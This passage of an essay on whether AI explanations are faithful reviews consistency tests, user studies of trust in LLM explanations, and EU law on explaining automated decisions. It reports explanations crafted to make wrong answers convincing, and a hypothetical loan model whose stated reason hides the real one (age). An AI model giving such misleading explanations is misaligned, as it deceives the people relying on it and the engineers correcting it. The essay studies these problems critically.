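
Arcuschin and colleagues also checked whether chance could explain the contradictory answers, such as the two about the Ajay River. For GPT-4o-mini, the share of contradictory pairs was similar at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1 (13.1, 13.7 and 12.7 per cent). When they collected many more answers from the eight most consistent models, an average of 76 per cent of the flagged pairs still met the conditions for being flagged, so most of the original cases for those models were not flukes, though about a quarter may have been.

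However, averages describe what a model tends to do, and the doctor has an explanation of a single run. If the model cites the ST segment in 90 per cent of its explanations and the segment has a large effect on average, the model is probably right to cite it in hers, but the averages can't confirm this for a single run.

The model assumption would be false even without randomness, because Haiku and a schoolchild can both add 36 and 59 and get 95 while using different methods. Tests that depend on this assumption therefore had this flaw before anyone applied them to language models.

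Running one prompt a thousand times doesn't show how sensitive the model is to wording, so the experimenter has to vary the wording as well. If deleting "flat ST segment" lowers the probability of "heart disease" by 35 points and deleting a comma lowers it by 2, the finding clearly mattered. If deleting the comma lowers it by 30, the test reveals little about the ST segment, but it does show that the model's output is very sensitive to small changes in wording. The objection does hold against any test that penalizes an explanation for changing when the input hardly changed, since the model's real reasons may have changed too.

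Stored knowledge is the most serious problem for erasure. Averaging over runs doesn't solve it, because a model that has memorized a film's reputation can fall back on it in every run. If the answer stays the same after words are deleted, those words may never have mattered, or they may have mattered originally and the model used its memory once they were gone. Replacing a flat ST segment with a normal one works better than deleting it, because the replacement gives the model contrary evidence. Planted codes work better still, since a model has no stored knowledge about a code such as #0. But Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that artificial inputs may contain patterns that a model can exploit to pass a test, which is a reason to prefer pairs of real patients where a dataset has them.

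### Explanations of wrong answers

A faithful explanation may still not help the person who reads it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared plain AI advice with advice that came with feature scores, similar examples or both. It found no evidence that any of these explanations helped people rely on the advice more appropriately.

Written explanations have had some better results. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far one party should trust another. With explanations from a language model, their accuracy was 29 per cent higher and their confidence 25 per cent higher. The effect is large, but the study was very small. A gain like this is also hard to interpret unless many of the explained answers are wrong, because an explanation that merely persuades people to accept the AI's answer will improve their accuracy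 whenever that answer is right.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high-school graduates, 25 for each of five conditions. They gave each participant eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Half of the answers were wrong by design, and few of the participants could have solved the problems themselves. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

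| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support as sharp a contrast as they draw. They conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones. But the gap between the table's two columns was 6 points for people who saw only the answer, and 21 points both for those who saw the full reasoning and for those who saw arguments on both sides. False trust, which the researchers define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest among people who saw only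 the answer, at 47 per cent. Each figure in the table rests on only about 100 judgements, so the 4 extra points of wrong answers that people accepted after a one-sided argument could easily be chance.

Participants rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the full reasoning. But a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the one-sided arguments after R1 had answered, and it played no part in producing those answers. High ratings therefore don't show that an explanation describes how an answer was produced. The studies of Bayesian networks that relied mainly on ratings have the same weakness.

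*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) gives clearer evidence of harm. People followed the AI more often when its prediction came with an explanation, and much of the increase came when the prediction was wrong. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, and the most persuasive explanations made them much slower.

An attacker could use explanations to make people trust wrong answers. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed more than 200 people explanations of right answers and explanations designed to make wrong answers convincing. The participants reported nearly the same trust in both. The most effective deceptive explanations imitated an expert, with citations or statistics in a neutral tone, and they worked best on harder questions and in fields such as medicine and business. Reported trust is weaker evidence than a decision, but a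 doctor reading about an unfamiliar disease is in much the same position as these participants.

Some kinds of information do help people catch mistakes. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), showing people sources made them less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on right ones. Inconsistencies in an explanation can also make readers more cautious. Random sampling causes some of these inconsistencies, so an operator who showed the doctor two contradictory runs would usefully warn her.

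### Judging an explanation by what people do with it

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose also judging explanations by their actionability, meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them. A model might give the doctor the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to her. Researchers would compare doctors who had such explanations with doctors who didn't, and record how accurate they were, how long they took and how often they wrongly overruled the model.

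An explanation can help people decide and still be false. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that claims to highlight the words a model relied on. The system actually highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would find the punctuation unconvincing, reject those answers and make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresented what the model had done. So a study of users cannot establish that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend measuring faithfulness directly, and measuring it by degree because they doubt that a perfectly faithful explanation will ever be found.

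Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and say that actionability complements faithfulness but does not replace it. But they also recommend treating a model's reasons as arguments to weigh rather than reports of how it reached its answer. Whether these positions conflict depends on the action. If the doctor reads that a flat ST segment can indicate poor blood flow and orders a scan, she is acting on a claim about hearts, so it doesn't matter whether that claim influenced the model. The arguments for and against in the exam study were useful in this way, though they could not have been R1's own reasons.

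People who act on a claim about a model need that claim to be true. Suppose a bank's model rejects a man's loan application because of his age, but the explanation he receives is that his savings are too low. He saves for a year, applies again and is rejected again. An engineer who believed the same explanation would correct the wrong part of the model.

### What European law asks for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what this means in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found the customer's credit too poor.

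The Court held that the customer could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their personal data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

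This standard requires both faithfulness and intelligibility, and its purpose is practical, since the Court wanted people to be able to contest decisions.

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of an AI system, if the system is on the Act's main list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and the decision seriously affects someone. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026. In May 2026, however, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the main rules for systems on that list to 2 December 2027, so it is debatable whether anyone can effectively use Article 86 before then. The doctor's patient probably couldn't use it in any case, because diagnostic software normally counts as a medical device, which the Act deals with separately.

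Where the law does apply, a derivation is the safest kind of explanation, provided the rules really produced the decision. A printout of weights or a circuit diagram would fail for the same reason as the complex formula. Attribution scores might identify the main elements of a decision, but they don't reliably show what would have changed it. A model's own account is easy to read, but a company that sent it out without testing it would have no basis for claiming it described what the model "actually applied".

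The Court's suggestion about different personal data amounts to a counterfactual, which a company can obtain by rerunning the model on an altered application. If the model samples its answers, the company has to state the counterfactual as a probability. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) proposes that a change to the input should count as a counterfactual explanation if it makes a significantly different output sufficiently likely. It criticizes methods that favour outputs close to the original, because they make such changes harder to find. A company might then tell an applicant that a higher income would have cut the chance of refusal from 60 to 10 per cent. It would also have to admit that the original application had a 40 per cent chance of success, and that a random draw was one of the main elements of the decision.
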